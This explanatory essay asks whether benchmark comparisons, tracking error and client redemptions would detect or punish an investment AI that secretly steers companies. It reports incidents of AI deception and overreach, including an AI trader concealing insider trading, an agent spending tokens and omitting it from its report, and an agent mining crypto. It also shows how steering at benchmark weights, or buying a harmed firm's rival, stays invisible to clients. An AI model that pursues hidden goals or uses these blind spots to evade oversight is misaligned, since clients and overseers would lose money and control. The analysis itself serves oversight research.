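# Return benchmarking, tracking error and redemptions as checks on an investment AI with hidden goals

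## How investors judge, restrict and dismiss a money manager

Money managers charge a fee to invest on behalf of others, chiefly pension schemes, insurers, charities and households. Nearly all of them are still human, but a few are now AI systems. Suppose a pension scheme puts $100 million into a share fund run by an AI and asks only for a good return. Unknown to the scheme, the AI also has the goal of getting a power company in the fund to serve data centres ahead of its other customers. Would the ordinary checks on money managers reveal this goal, or at least lead the scheme to withdraw its money?

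An investment AI is a system that decides, alone or with light human approval, how to invest clients' money or vote their shares. Its hidden goal is an aim that the clients did not set and do not know about. Steering means using invested capital, votes or access to management to change what a company does. The AI in the example could buy more shares in the power company, vote against directors who resist, or press its case in meetings with the chief executive. Large managers routinely vote shares and talk to management on investors' behalf, which is called stewardship, so none of these acts would look odd on its own.

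### The mandate, the benchmark and the exit

A client's first control over a manager is the mandate, the contract or set of rules that specifies what the manager may hold, how far it may deviate from its benchmark and how it may use shareholder votes. The pension scheme's mandate might confine the fund to large listed companies, cap the size of any one holding and forbid borrowing. A fund for the general public sets out these rules in its prospectus.

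Once the fund is running, clients judge the manager by comparing the fund's return with a benchmark, which is an index or reference portfolio they could have held instead at little cost. A gain of 6.5 per cent, for example, is a poor result in a year when the whole market rose 15 per cent.

If the comparison stays poor for long enough, the client leaves. An investor in a shared fund withdraws money, which is called a redemption, while a large institution with its own portfolio ends the manager's contract. A fund's flows are the money entering it minus the money leaving it. Managers usually charge a percentage of assets, so outflows reduce their income. Outflows would also reduce the number of shares that an AI with a hidden goal could vote.

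Every strategy has a capacity, the amount of money it can manage before its own trades use up its advantage, so a manager may not want more money. KSL's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* reports that Bridgewater, a large American hedge fund firm, restricted new money into its main fund and returned some to clients in the hope that a smaller fund would earn higher returns.

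These checks were developed for human managers, but the same calculations work for an AI because holdings, returns and withdrawals are measured the same way whoever picks the shares. The checks are a weaker deterrent for an AI, which risks only being replaced and losing the capital, while a person who abuses a mandate risks losing their career and licence, and occasionally going to prison. Even replacing the AI may not work, because a client who moves to another fund house will still have the same model if both houses license it.

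### A fund small enough to work through

Suppose the benchmark holds just five companies, including a retailer and a power company. The AI copies the benchmark's weights, except that it moves 5 per cent of the fund from the retailer to the power company, to gain more votes there and make its management more likely to listen.

| Company | Share of benchmark (%) | Share of fund (%) | Active weight (points) | Return in the year (%) |
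|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 30 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Retailer | 25 | 20 | −5 | 10 |
| Drug maker | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Software firm | 15 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Power company | 10 | 15 | +5 | 2 |

A company's active weight is its share of the fund minus its share of the benchmark. Multiplying each company's share by its return and adding the results gives a return of 6.9 per cent for the benchmark and 6.5 per cent for the fund. The fund's return minus the benchmark's is the active return, here −0.4 per cent. Managers would call this a shortfall of 40 basis points, a basis point being one hundredth of a percentage point. On $100 million, the shortfall is $400,000, all of it from having 5 per cent of the money in a company that earned 2 per cent instead of one that earned 10 per cent.

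The steering cost is the yearly return a fund gives up because of steering, as a percentage of its assets. If the AI bought the extra power shares only to gain influence, steering cost the fund 0.4 per cent that year. But in a year when the power company did better than the retailer, the same position would have made money, so the average over many years is what matters. The client sees only that the fund lagged and does not know why.

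A fund with active returns of −0.4, 1.9, 1.3, −0.3 and 0.5 per cent over five years has an average active return of 0.6 per cent. Tracking error, the yearly standard deviation of active return, measures how widely the results scatter around that average. The five deviations are −1.0, 1.3, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.1, and their squares add up to 4.0. Dividing by four (one less than the number of years, the usual correction for a small sample) gives 1.0, and the square root of that is a tracking error of 1.0 per cent. The information ratio is the average active return divided by the tracking error, which is 0.6 for this fund. Analysts mostly work with monthly figures and scale them up to a year.

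Suppose steering had cost the fund 0.2 per cent in each of those years. Without it, the average excess return would have been 0.8 per cent and the information ratio 0.8. The tracking error would have been 1.0 per cent either way, because subtracting the same amount every year lowers the average without changing the spread.

A manager can also beat a benchmark by taking more risk, which requires little skill. Alpha corrects for this by measuring the average return beyond what the fund's market and style risks explain (a style risk is a tilt towards, for example, small or cheap companies). If the fund tends to move 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent the benchmark moves, and the benchmark has beaten cash by 5 percentage points a year, the extra market risk accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 percentage points by which the fund beat the benchmark, leaving an alpha of 0.1 points.

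Real funds publish limits in the same terms. In October 2026 the Swiss manager Pictet listed an emerging-markets fund in which an AI model picks the shares. DAS INVESTMENT's *Pictet startet KI-ETF für Schwellenländer* (2026) reports that the fund aims to beat its index by about 1 per cent a year after fees, with a tracking error of at most 2 per cent. A fund that hit both figures exactly would have an information ratio of 0.5 and, if active returns are normally distributed, would trail its index in roughly three years out of ten. This is why sensible clients do not dismiss a manager over one bad year.

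### How freely investors can leave

An index fund copies its benchmark, so its active weights are close to zero and clients judge it on how low its fees are and how closely it copies the benchmark. An active fund departs from the benchmark to try to beat it. Investors can normally redeem from an ordinary index or active fund on any business day, at the current value of its holdings. Many index funds and a growing number of active ones are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares investors can sell on a stock exchange at any time during the trading day. A pension scheme with its own portfolio can usually dismiss the manager at a few weeks' notice, though finding a successor takes longer.

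Hedge funds serve institutions and the wealthy, and have more freedom to borrow and to bet on falling prices. Their investors commonly accept a lock-up of about a year, then can withdraw once a quarter with one to three months' notice. Many hedge funds also have gates, which cap how much money can be withdrawn at once. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies or large stakes in unlisted ones, hold investors' money for about ten years. An investor who wants to leave early has to find a buyer for their share of the fund, often at a discount.

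So investors tend to find it hardest to withdraw their money where the manager has the most control over companies, as in private funds, which may appoint a company's board. Index funds are an exception. Their investors can withdraw within a day, even though the firms that run the funds are among the largest shareholders of most big listed companies.

### How much money AI runs today

Very little money is in funds that AI runs by itself. Reuters, in a report that CNA carried in October 2026, counted fewer than half a dozen ETFs in which AI does everything from research to stock selection. Together they managed about $30 million of the industry's nearly $17 trillion, or less than $2 in every million. The $17 trillion cannot be the world total, since Világgazdaság's *Lenullázták a világ egyik legnépszerűbb befektetését* (2026), using LSEG Lipper figures, reports $22.8 trillion in ETF assets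 worldwide at the end of October.

These few funds had all beaten the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Two funds from the Israeli manager FinQ had gained about 24 and 25 per cent since February, against 11 per cent for the index. All the records were shorter than nine months, which is far too short to tell skill from luck. Tal Schwartz, whose firm Ai Funds launched one of these funds in August, nonetheless told Reuters that he expects performance to win investors over. He contrasted his product with the rest of the industry in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, saying that "most of what the industry calls 'AI-powered' is really AI-assisted."

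Several hedge funds announced in 2026 give most of the work to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), but they differ in what people still approve. At Magnetar Capital, hundreds of bots research shares and make recommendations, while humans make the final decision on every trade, according to Parmar (2026), in *How One Hedge Fund Is Replacing Human Analysts With AI Bots*. *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Poesis, a small Californian firm, where agents propose trades and help to time them, and the founders' team sets the risk limits and approves every trade. The founders have traded their own money this way since August and plan to admit outside investors in early 2027.

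Lumenai Investments planned to go further and have agents make the decisions, while people would handle only governance, risk supervision and strategy, according to its press release *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026). At Abundance, a firm started by a co-founder of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, AI alone already runs some stock-picking strategies, including executing the trades. The firm trades mostly its own capital for now, as News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots* reports.

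Human approval of trades is a real but partial safeguard. An agent with a hidden goal could attach a sound investment case to the purchase it wants, and approving trades does not cover votes at shareholder meetings. Poesis also ran a one-week experiment in which teams of agents managed two strategies with full autonomy, and The Insider reports that both stayed within their mandates. That is mildly reassuring about whether agents obey limits, but it does not show whether an agent would pursue a hidden goal within those limits.

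Bridgewater's AIA Macro fund has the largest sum near AI control in these accounts. It uses AI to make investment decisions and manages over $4.5 billion, KSL reports, about 150 times as much as all the AI-only ETFs combined. Bridgewater's disclosure *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* states that AI tools generate the strategy's investment logic. But the fund's head, Greg Jensen, says in Basak (2024), *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, that humans help with risk management, data and trade execution, and that investors often asked him how he would stop the machine "from getting out of control". A macro fund is also poorly suited to steering companies because it trades mainly bonds, currencies, commodities and whole indices, which carry few or no votes.

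Funds where AI only assists hold far more money than AI-only funds. DAS INVESTMENT reports that Pictet's range of AI-assisted ETFs alone has raised more than $1 billion since its European launch this year, over thirty times the total in AI-only ETFs. In a February survey by the consultancy Mercer, 55 per cent of asset managers said AI was part of the process in at least one of their strategies, and 91 per cent planned to use it more. Some also use it in voting their clients' shares.

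Private investors have begun to let AI agents trade in their accounts. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, an executive at Moomoo guesses that agents could execute about 20 per cent of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026. The mandate for these agents is whatever the owner typed into a prompt, and nobody checks the returns against a benchmark unless the owner does.

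### Whether AI systems have hidden goals

Researchers know that a language model can hold an objective its users cannot see, because they have deliberately built such models. The AI developer Anthropic has one, based on the openly available Llama-3.3-70B, that exploits flaws in the automatic grader used in its training and conceals that it does so. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to catch it, in which a second, "honest" persona of the same model reviews each answer and reports what the model did. This method detected the concealed behaviour with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with a reported baseline of almost zero. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a related test from 2025, a blind game that assessed eight auditing techniques as auditors examined a model with a planted objective. These experiments show that a model's goal can be hidden and sometimes found, but they do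 not measure how often hidden goals arise by themselves. The evidence on that comes from accidents. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, during security tests with reduced safeguards, its models had used unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems, against the goals of their assigned tasks. An agent called ROME, which Alibaba-linked researchers were training, took computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and its task did not require it. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the researchers regard this as a side effect of training by reward rather than a goal the agent chose.

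Nobody appears to have found an investment AI with a hidden goal. The nearest cases involve hidden methods. In a 2023 simulation by the safety organisation Apollo Research, staff of an imaginary investment firm told an AI trader about a secret merger, then said the firm was struggling. The AI used the tip to buy shares and denied doing so, as Forexlive's *Experiment shows Artificial Intelligence making illegal (insider) trades, covering it up* (2023) recounts. The model was GPT-4, now long superseded, and Apollo considered its behaviour a mistake rather than strategic deception, according to Meta.mk's *Вештачката интелигенција претставува опасност и од „инсајдерско“ тргување*.

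In a newer case, which was not staged, an OpenAI model working on a prototype for crypto trading needed test tokens, found an account whose recovery phrase was public, and spent that account's balance. The tokens were worthless, but the model didn't mention what it had done in its final report, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* dates the incident to 26 June 2026 and OpenAI's discovery of it to 25 September. In both episodes the AI was doing the task people had set and hid how it had done it, whereas the AI in the pension scheme's fund would be pursuing an aim of its own. No such case is known, but that is only weak reassurance because AI-run funds are few and young.

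### Three views and the facts that divide them

Optimists expect that an AI's steering toward its hidden goals will lower its returns, that the fund will lag its benchmark, and that clients will withdraw their money. Sceptics can answer that most steering, especially through votes and private conversations, barely affects a fund's portfolio weights or return, so a benchmark comparison would not reveal it. A more pessimistic view is that an AI able to beat the market could cover the losses from steering with its higher returns and would be given more money to steer with, much as successful Chinese quantitative funds have drawn large inflows.

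The disagreement turns on four matters of fact:

- how much return a fund gives up when it influences a company
- how many years of results a client needs to tell a small, steady sacrifice from bad luck
- whether mandates forbid the votes and conversations that steering would use, or only limit what a fund may hold
- whether investors really do leave weak funds and join strong ones

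## The case that steering would show in returns and cost the AI its capital

The optimistic view assumes an AI that can find the portfolio with the highest expected return its mandate allows. If the AI holds a different portfolio to gain influence over a power company, its expected return will be lower, or at best the same. An equally skilled AI without a hidden goal would outperform it on average by that difference, which is the steering cost.

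The AI also gives up return every year, because it needs its power company shares at each year's shareholder meeting, so its record gets steadily worse. If it disappoints clients, they can leave as they would leave a mediocre human manager, without suspecting a hidden goal, and their withdrawals reduce the money it can steer with.

An AI that foresees losing capital if it steers has a reason to hold back from the start. If several AI managers compete, money should gradually move to those that steer least, even if no client ever learns which ones they are. This check works without anyone looking inside a model, which is an advantage because researchers have mostly tested methods for finding hidden objectives on models they built for those tests.

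### Withdrawal as a control on managers

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) examines how organisations survive when the people making decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. It argues that they do so by having some people propose and carry out decisions, and others approve and monitor them. A large company does this with layers of management under a board of directors. Mutual funds, which pool the public's money, have a further control because their investors can redeem their shares on demand.

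Fama and Jensen describe such a withdrawal as "a form of partial takeover or liquidation". Each investor can take assets away from the manager this way without launching a takeover bid or winning a vote. Selling shares in an ordinary company does much less, because a new shareholder replaces the old one and the managers keep control of the company's assets.

An AI could try to protect its influence by selling other holdings first, but steering would then cost the fund more. The $100 million fund holds 15 per cent of its money in a power company, against 10 per cent in the benchmark. If clients withdraw $30 million and the AI keeps all $15 million of its power shares, they become 21 per cent of the fund. The active weight rises from 5 percentage points to more than 11, so if the power company lags for another year, the shortfall would be more than twice as large relative to the fund's assets.

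Fama and Jensen expect the boards of mutual funds to do little except watch for problems that redemption hardly protects against, such as fraud and theft. Steering can lower returns, as poor management does, and redemption deals with that. But steering also resembles fraud, because the AI conceals what it is doing with other people's assets. So even in Fama and Jensen's theory, which gives redemption the central role, any steering that leaves returns intact is a matter for the board or the regulator.

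Investors in an AI-run fund would also have to rely more on redemption as a check. In Fama and Jensen's account, colleagues watch one another partly because their own careers depend on how well the organisation judges performance, but an AI that runs a fund by itself has no colleagues to watch it.

*Taking Exit Rights Seriously* (Morley and Curtis, 2010) goes further, arguing that the right to leave almost eliminates investors' reasons to use any other control. A mutual fund redeems its shares at net asset value, which is the value of its holdings minus its debts, divided by the number of shares. This price does not depend on how well the manager will invest in future. If two funds have identical holdings today, but one is run by an AI that will sacrifice 1 per cent a year for influence, their shares have the same net asset value, so a client can switch to the better fund without paying extra.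 Shareholders in a badly run company have no such option, because the price they can sell at already reflects the bad management.

The client also has no financial reason to stay and vote out the manager or sue over fees. Either might improve the fund's future returns, but neither would raise the price at which the client can redeem today. Morley and Curtis therefore expect investors of every size to leave or do nothing, as long as they can find one competitive fund of the same kind. They compare funds to car tyres and breakfast cereal, which dissatisfied customers stop buying.

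Clients can easily punish an AI whose steering lowers returns, because they can withdraw their money without proof or a lawyer. But a client who leaves has little reason to find out what went wrong or to warn anyone else, so an AI could lose many clients without anyone discovering its hidden goal. Morley and Curtis acknowledge that investors who stay in a weak fund cannot count on others to improve it. *Locked In*, a 2015 reply to them, describes people who own funds indirectly and have neither the power nor the incentive to influence them, because their accounts, though very important to them, are tiny relative to the fund.

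The argument is also harder to apply to steering because Morley and Curtis build it around fees, which funds have to publish and which financial economists regard as the most reliable predictor of a mutual fund's returns. Clients can find a cheaper fund by reading the documents. A steering cost reduces the client's return just as a fee does, but no prospectus lists it, so clients can only infer it from results.

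### Leaving without understanding why

Clients react to results they cannot explain, and they can be right to. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines managers who exploit price differences between similar assets. In one example, two near-identical contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A manager buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one, expecting to profit when the prices meet. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the manager has to pay the exchange 5,000 marks. The trade is now more attractive because the gap has doubled, but clients who don't understand it see only a loss. They may refuse to provide more money or withdraw some of what they have invested.

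Shleifer and Vishny express this reaction with a simple rule. If x is the value at the end of a period of each dollar invested at the start, the fund's assets are multiplied by

G(x) = ax + 1 − a

where a, which is at least 1, measures how strongly clients react. They set the benchmark return at zero, so x = 1 means that the manager has matched it. Suppose a $100 million fund loses 10 per cent, making x = 0.9. If a = 1, nobody withdraws and $90 million remains. If a = 3, only $70 million remains, because clients take out $20 million on top of the $10 million loss.

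Shleifer and Vishny consider the reaction rational. A poor result may come from random error, from a market that has temporarily moved further from true values, or from a manager with little ability. Clients cannot tell which, so they lower their opinion of the manager. Steering adds another possible cause, but clients need not distinguish it from incompetence, because either is a good reason to leave. An honest AI with bad luck will lose capital too, which is unfair to it but does not weaken the check on a dishonest one.

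Their reasoning also implies that the check could weaken as AI spreads. When managers differ more in ability, clients learn more from a bad result and should react more strongly to it. If all managers were equally able, clients would attribute a shortfall to bad luck and might even expect better returns afterwards. Funds that license the same few models might look equally able, so their clients would have less reason to leave a fund that lagged.

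Offering clients the right to withdraw also doesn't show that a manager can be trusted. Stein (2005), in *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?*, compares open-end funds, which redeem shares on demand, with closed-end funds, which do not. In his model, able managers offer redemption to signal their quality, and poor managers copy them to avoid losing clients. Every fund ends up offering it, so it doesn't help clients tell able managers from poor ones. Stein reports that open-end funds held 96 per cent of American mutual fund assets at the end of 2002. An AI with a hidden goal would have the same motive to offer redemption as any other manager.

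### Pinter's model of a divided AI

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) models an AI directly and finds a restraint that works without anyone withdrawing money. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives Pinter's own views. It models firms that produce goods, so its results apply to investment funds only by analogy.

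Many identical firms each have an amount A of AI capacity. In each firm, an AI agent puts part of the capacity, a, into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. Here a no longer stands for the client reaction above. The owner then hires workers, who cannot produce anything without useful AI services. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity.

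The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. It chooses b to maximise

m(X) · Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit, X is the total capacity that all agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep after allowing for a possible loss across the whole economy. The number ψ measures how much the agent cares about its score, and b₀ determines how quickly additional diversion stops being worthwhile. When the agent diverts anything at all, its best choice satisfies

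m(X) · Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

where Πₐ is the profit from one more unit of useful work. In words, the agent diverts capacity until the expected profit lost on the next unit equals what that unit would add to its score.

Price changes limit how much agents divert. When agents everywhere divert capacity, less useful AI is left, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI is then worth more, because it is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. In Pinter's numerical example, which sets A at 1, one more unit of useful work adds 0.20 to profit if agents divert nothing and 0.35 if they divert half their capacity. Total profit is lower in the second case, but an agent that diverts more gives up more profit per unit than before. If ψ is small enough, the agent diverts nothing, so an AI can have a misaligned goal and never act on it.

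Diversion also raises the probability of an economy-wide loss, q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so the expected share they keep is m = 1 − q + ρq. The loss does not affect the agent's score. More diversion therefore lowers the expected reward for useful work but not the reward for the unauthorised task, which encourages still more diversion.

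This feedback can produce two stable outcomes from the same starting conditions. With ψ = 0.023, b₀ = 0.1, ξ = 5 and a loss that destroys 99 per cent of output, the agents may divert about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. There is also an equilibrium at 35 per cent, but it is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations would grow and move them away from it. At 3 per cent, the formula puts the probability of the loss at about 14 per cent, and both sides of the agent's condition equal roughly 0.177. At 87 per cent, the loss is almost certain. The agents have the same goals in both outcomes, which differ only in how much diversion the agents expect from one another.

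In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to earn dishonestly. This reduces diversion, but when all firms do it, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. More verification alone does not always leave people better off. Under the model's conditions, shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification does leave them better off, because it reduces diversion and the risk of a common loss without sacrificing useful output.

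Another extension puts one controller in charge of the agents at many firms, much as one AI model might serve many fund houses. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its firms' wage bill, which makes diversion more attractive, but also that it exposes all its firms to the common loss, which makes it less attractive. If labour receives 40 per cent of output and there is no common risk, a controller of every firm counts only 60 per cent of the marginal profit from useful work that separate agents would count. If the common risk is large enough, the controller has less reason to divert than separate agents would.

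To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for parameter values for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply a single outcome, in which agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and a common loss has a yearly probability of between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. These figures are weak evidence. Pinter points out that low diversion was largely an input, since the questions asked how much agents would divert without common risk. Two of the models' 36 scenarios imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

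A similar price effect could occur among funds. If many AIs bought power companies for influence, they would push up those companies' share prices and lower their expected returns. The companies they neglected would become cheaper, so ordinary investing would pay better at the margin. But this would restrain an AI only if it cared about returns. Pinter includes returns in the agent's objective and suggests that profits might pay for its computing power. An investment AI that cared only about steering would value returns only as a way to keep its capital, so it would have no reason to value them if clients never withdrew. The closest equivalent to redemption would be firms switching to another AI provider, which Pinter leaves to future work.

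The comparison with funds also shows two weaknesses in the optimistic case. In the model, anything the AI diverts is taken from useful work, whereas an actual AI can cast a vote without giving up a good investment. If steering contributed to a market-wide crash, the benchmark would fall along with the fund, so the active return would not reveal the damage.

### How far poor returns shrink the fund

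Poor returns reduce an AI's capital even if no client leaves, but only slowly. After 20 years, a fund that loses 1 per cent of its assets to steering every year has about 82 per cent of what it would otherwise have had, and after 69 years it has half. If the benchmark returns 7 per cent a year, a $100 million fund that would otherwise match it grows to about $317 million in 20 years instead of $387 million. The AI would then control more than three times its original capital, though a smaller share of the market.

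Withdrawals change the result greatly. The table applies Shleifer and Vishny's rule each year to the fund's return relative to its benchmark. It shows the fund's assets after 20 years as a percentage of the assets of a fund that matches the benchmark and neither gains nor loses clients. The client reactions are illustrative, not estimates.

| Steering cost per year | No withdrawals (a = 1) | Moderate reaction (a = 3) | Strong reaction (a = 5) |
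|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96 | 89 | 82 |
| 1% | 82 | 54 | 36 |
| 3% | 54 | 15 | 4 |

If steering costs 3 per cent a year, even a moderate reaction from clients takes away most of the AI's capital. At 0.2 per cent, the AI keeps about four-fifths of it even when clients react strongly. The table also favours the optimists' case, because it assumes that clients respond to each shortfall at once. Ordinary variation in returns can hide a gap of 1 per cent for a long time.

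Large clients tend to withdraw all their money at once. If a pension scheme owns a fifth of the fund, its withdrawal removes more capital than 20 years of steering at a cost of 1 per cent a year. The optimistic view therefore depends on clients noticing the shortfall and withdrawing, because the shortfall alone would leave the AI with most of its capital for decades.

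## The case that benchmarks cannot see most steering

Clients can react only to a shortfall they can see, and steering often leaves no gap between the fund and its benchmark. If an AI harms a company that the benchmark also holds, the benchmark's return falls too. The comparison then shows only the damage from holding more of the company than the benchmark does.

### Why the damage cancels out

Let wᵢ be company i's share of the fund at the start of the year and bᵢ its share of the benchmark. If steering lowers the company's return by dᵢ, the fund loses wᵢ × dᵢ on that holding. Adding up over all companies gives

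fund's loss = Σ wᵢdᵢ

benchmark's loss = Σ bᵢdᵢ

Active return therefore changes by

−Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ

The term in brackets is the active weight. Where it is zero, steering can do any amount of damage without changing the active return.

Suppose a company makes up 1 per cent of an index, and an AI persuades the company's management to take on a project that cuts the company's value by 10 per cent. The index's return falls by 0.10 percentage points. The effect on the AI's own fund depends on how much of the company the fund holds.

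| Company's share of fund (%) | Fund's loss (points) | Index's loss (points) | Change in active return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The fund with 1 per cent in the company matches its index exactly. The fund with 0.5 per cent appears to have outperformed, although its own AI caused the loss and its clients are poorer. The fund with 2 per cent trails its index by only half of what it lost on the company.

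If a company's weight is w in the fund and a smaller b in the benchmark, the fraction of the damage visible in the fund's active return is (w − b)/w. The five-company fund described earlier had 15 per cent in the power company, against 10 per cent in the benchmark, so a third would be visible. If steering took 4 points off the power company's return, the $100 million fund would lose $600,000, but its active return would fall by only $200,000.

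The other standard measures do not detect steering at benchmark weights either. Such steering does not change any month's active return, so tracking error and the information ratio stay the same. Alpha against the same benchmark is also unchanged.

Benchmarking can also miss some steering in an active fund. The fund's active weights add up to zero, because the fund and the benchmark each total 100 per cent. If an AI lowered every company's return by the same amount, the fund's return and the benchmark's would therefore fall equally, provided the fund held only benchmark companies and no cash.

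The derivation covers only harm done to companies. If the fund gives up return by buying extra shares for their votes, the full loss still shows up against the benchmark. The optimistic case therefore holds for an AI that distorts its portfolio, but not for one that keeps the benchmark's weights and uses the votes attached to its shares.

How many votes a manager has depends on its size. Most large indices weight companies by market value, so a manager that tracks the whole market and holds 5 per cent of its value owns about 5 per cent of every company. The $100 million fund with 1 per cent of its money in a $50 billion company owns only 0.002 per cent of that company. To influence a vote, its AI would need to take a large and visible position or win over other shareholders.

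For now this protects clients of the AI-only ETFs, which are tiny. The danger is greater where an AI helps a very large manager vote. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index managers, together cast about 25 per cent of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Extrapolating from past growth, they estimated the figure could reach 40 per cent within two decades.

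### When rivals gain or the index changes

The example assumes that steering affects no other company and that the index does not change its weights in response. Neither is always true.

Suppose the harmed company has a rival, also 1 per cent of the index, which wins some of its customers and rises 6 per cent. The index now loses 0.04 points instead of 0.10, and so does a fund that copies it, so the fund's active return is still zero. But a fund with 1 per cent in the harmed company and 3 per cent in the rival would beat the index by 0.12 points. An AI that knows which company it is about to harm can buy the rival beforehand, and its clients would probably attribute the gain to skill.

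Steering may even raise the return of the whole index. *Common Ownership, Competition and Corporate Governance* (Denicolò and Panunzi, 2024) models investors who buy stakes in competing companies because they expect the companies to compete less and earn more. In the model, weaker monitoring of management limits how far this goes. In a lawsuit over coal, American states allege that three index managers persuaded competitors to compete less. If an AI did the same, the companies' customers would bear the cost, and the fund's clients would have no loss to notice.

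Changes in index weights usually make little difference. If the harmed company's shares fall 10 per cent, its weight in a value-weighted index drops from 1 per cent to about 0.90 per cent. Its weight in a fund that copies the index drops by the same amount without any trading, so the active weight remains zero.

This changes if the company shrinks so much that it leaves the index. If the AI keeps the shares for their votes, its active weight equals its whole holding, and any further loss on them reduces its return relative to the benchmark in full. If it sells, as an index fund would, it loses the votes. An AI that wants to steer the same company for years therefore has some reason not to damage it too badly, particularly if the company is small.

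### Why index managers gain little from good stewardship

Legal scholars found the same cancellation when they asked why index funds do so little to improve the companies they own. Bebchuk and Hirst consider a manager whose funds hold $1 billion of a company's shares. If better stewardship would raise the company's value by 0.1 per cent, the funds' investors gain $1 million. A manager that charges 0.1 per cent a year collects an extra $1,000 annually, worth about $10,000 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The investors would want the manager to spend up to $1 million, but spending more than $10,000 would leave the manager worse off.

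Competition doesn't close this gap, because a rival that tracks the same index owns the same company and gains just as much without paying for the work. Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that competition between such funds gives a manager "precisely zero additional incentive" to invest in stewardship. Lund (2018), in *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting*, adds that active funds can gain even more from the index fund's effort, because they can buy more of the improved company. In the formula above, an improvement is a negative dᵢ, so it helps only funds with a positive active weight get ahead.

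Some scholars reply that index funds also compete with active funds, and can keep investors by improving how companies in general are run. Bebchuk and Hirst doubt that this matters much, because if stewardship improves some companies, the active funds that hold more of them will still beat the index.

Both papers are about human managers who do too little, and neither considers an AI with a hidden goal. Applying them to such an AI is an inference, but the same arithmetic applies whether a holding's value falls or rises. If steering reduced the value of the $1 billion holding by 10 per cent, investors would lose $100 million. The manager would lose about $1 million in fees and would not fall behind any rival that tracks the same index.

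Bebchuk and Hirst also give a condition for when a manager will side with a company's management against its own investors' interests:

0 < ΔV < C/θ

Here ΔV is what the investors would gain if the manager opposed the company, C is what opposing it would cost the manager, and θ is the fraction of the gain that the manager captures, 1 per cent in the example. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared about fees would steer whenever steering was worth more to it than θ times the investors' loss. If θ is 1 per cent, a hidden goal that the AI valued at $1 million would outweigh any loss to investors below $100 million. An AI that did not care about fees would have even less reason to avoid steering.

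The inference is weaker for behaviour, because the same weak incentives make human managers passive. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three big index managers speak privately with only a small minority of their companies and tend to vote with management. Lund counted about 15 people at Vanguard handling voting and company meetings for some 13,000 companies, and about 20 at BlackRock for some 14,000. A hidden goal would give an AI the motive these managers lack, and an AI could easily study every ballot.

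But an AI that behaved very differently from its human predecessors would attract attention, and the firm using it might have commercial reasons to restrain it. Company pension plans known as 401(k)s supplied between 14 and 20 per cent of each big manager's American client assets in 2017, according to Bebchuk and Hirst, and company executives can influence who runs those plans. An executive who felt harassed by the AI could complain to the firm, which would want to keep managing the plan's money. Executives would have no reason to complain about steering they welcome, such as votes for a chief executive's costly expansion.

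The people who supervise the AI's votes may have little financial reason to catch its mistakes. Lund reports that the index managers do not tie their governance teams' pay to fund performance.

### Separating the monitor from the loss

*Delegated Blocks* (Dasgupta and Mathews, 2026) uses a formal model to show how handing shares to a manager weakens the link between owning a company and looking after it. Someone who directly owns 10 per cent of a company bears 10 per cent of any harm to it, and so has a reason to monitor it, which here means making a costly effort to raise its value. That reason grows stronger as their stake increases. Once a fund holds the shares, its managers decide how much to monitor, while its clients bear most of the resulting gain or loss.

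In the model, the fund owns a fraction α of a single company, and the managers own a fraction φ of the fund. Their own stake in the company is therefore φα. They choose their effort m so that

φα · μ′(m) = c′(m)

where μ′(m) is the value that a little more effort adds to the company and c′(m) is what that effort costs the managers. A large fund whose managers own almost none of it will hardly monitor at all.

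Clients could pay managers to monitor companies more, but each client has a reason not to, because investors outside the fund also benefit from its monitoring through any shares they own themselves. They must join the fund to get its other service, a better spread of risk. Managers who can dictate terms therefore charge for spreading risk and drop the monitoring.

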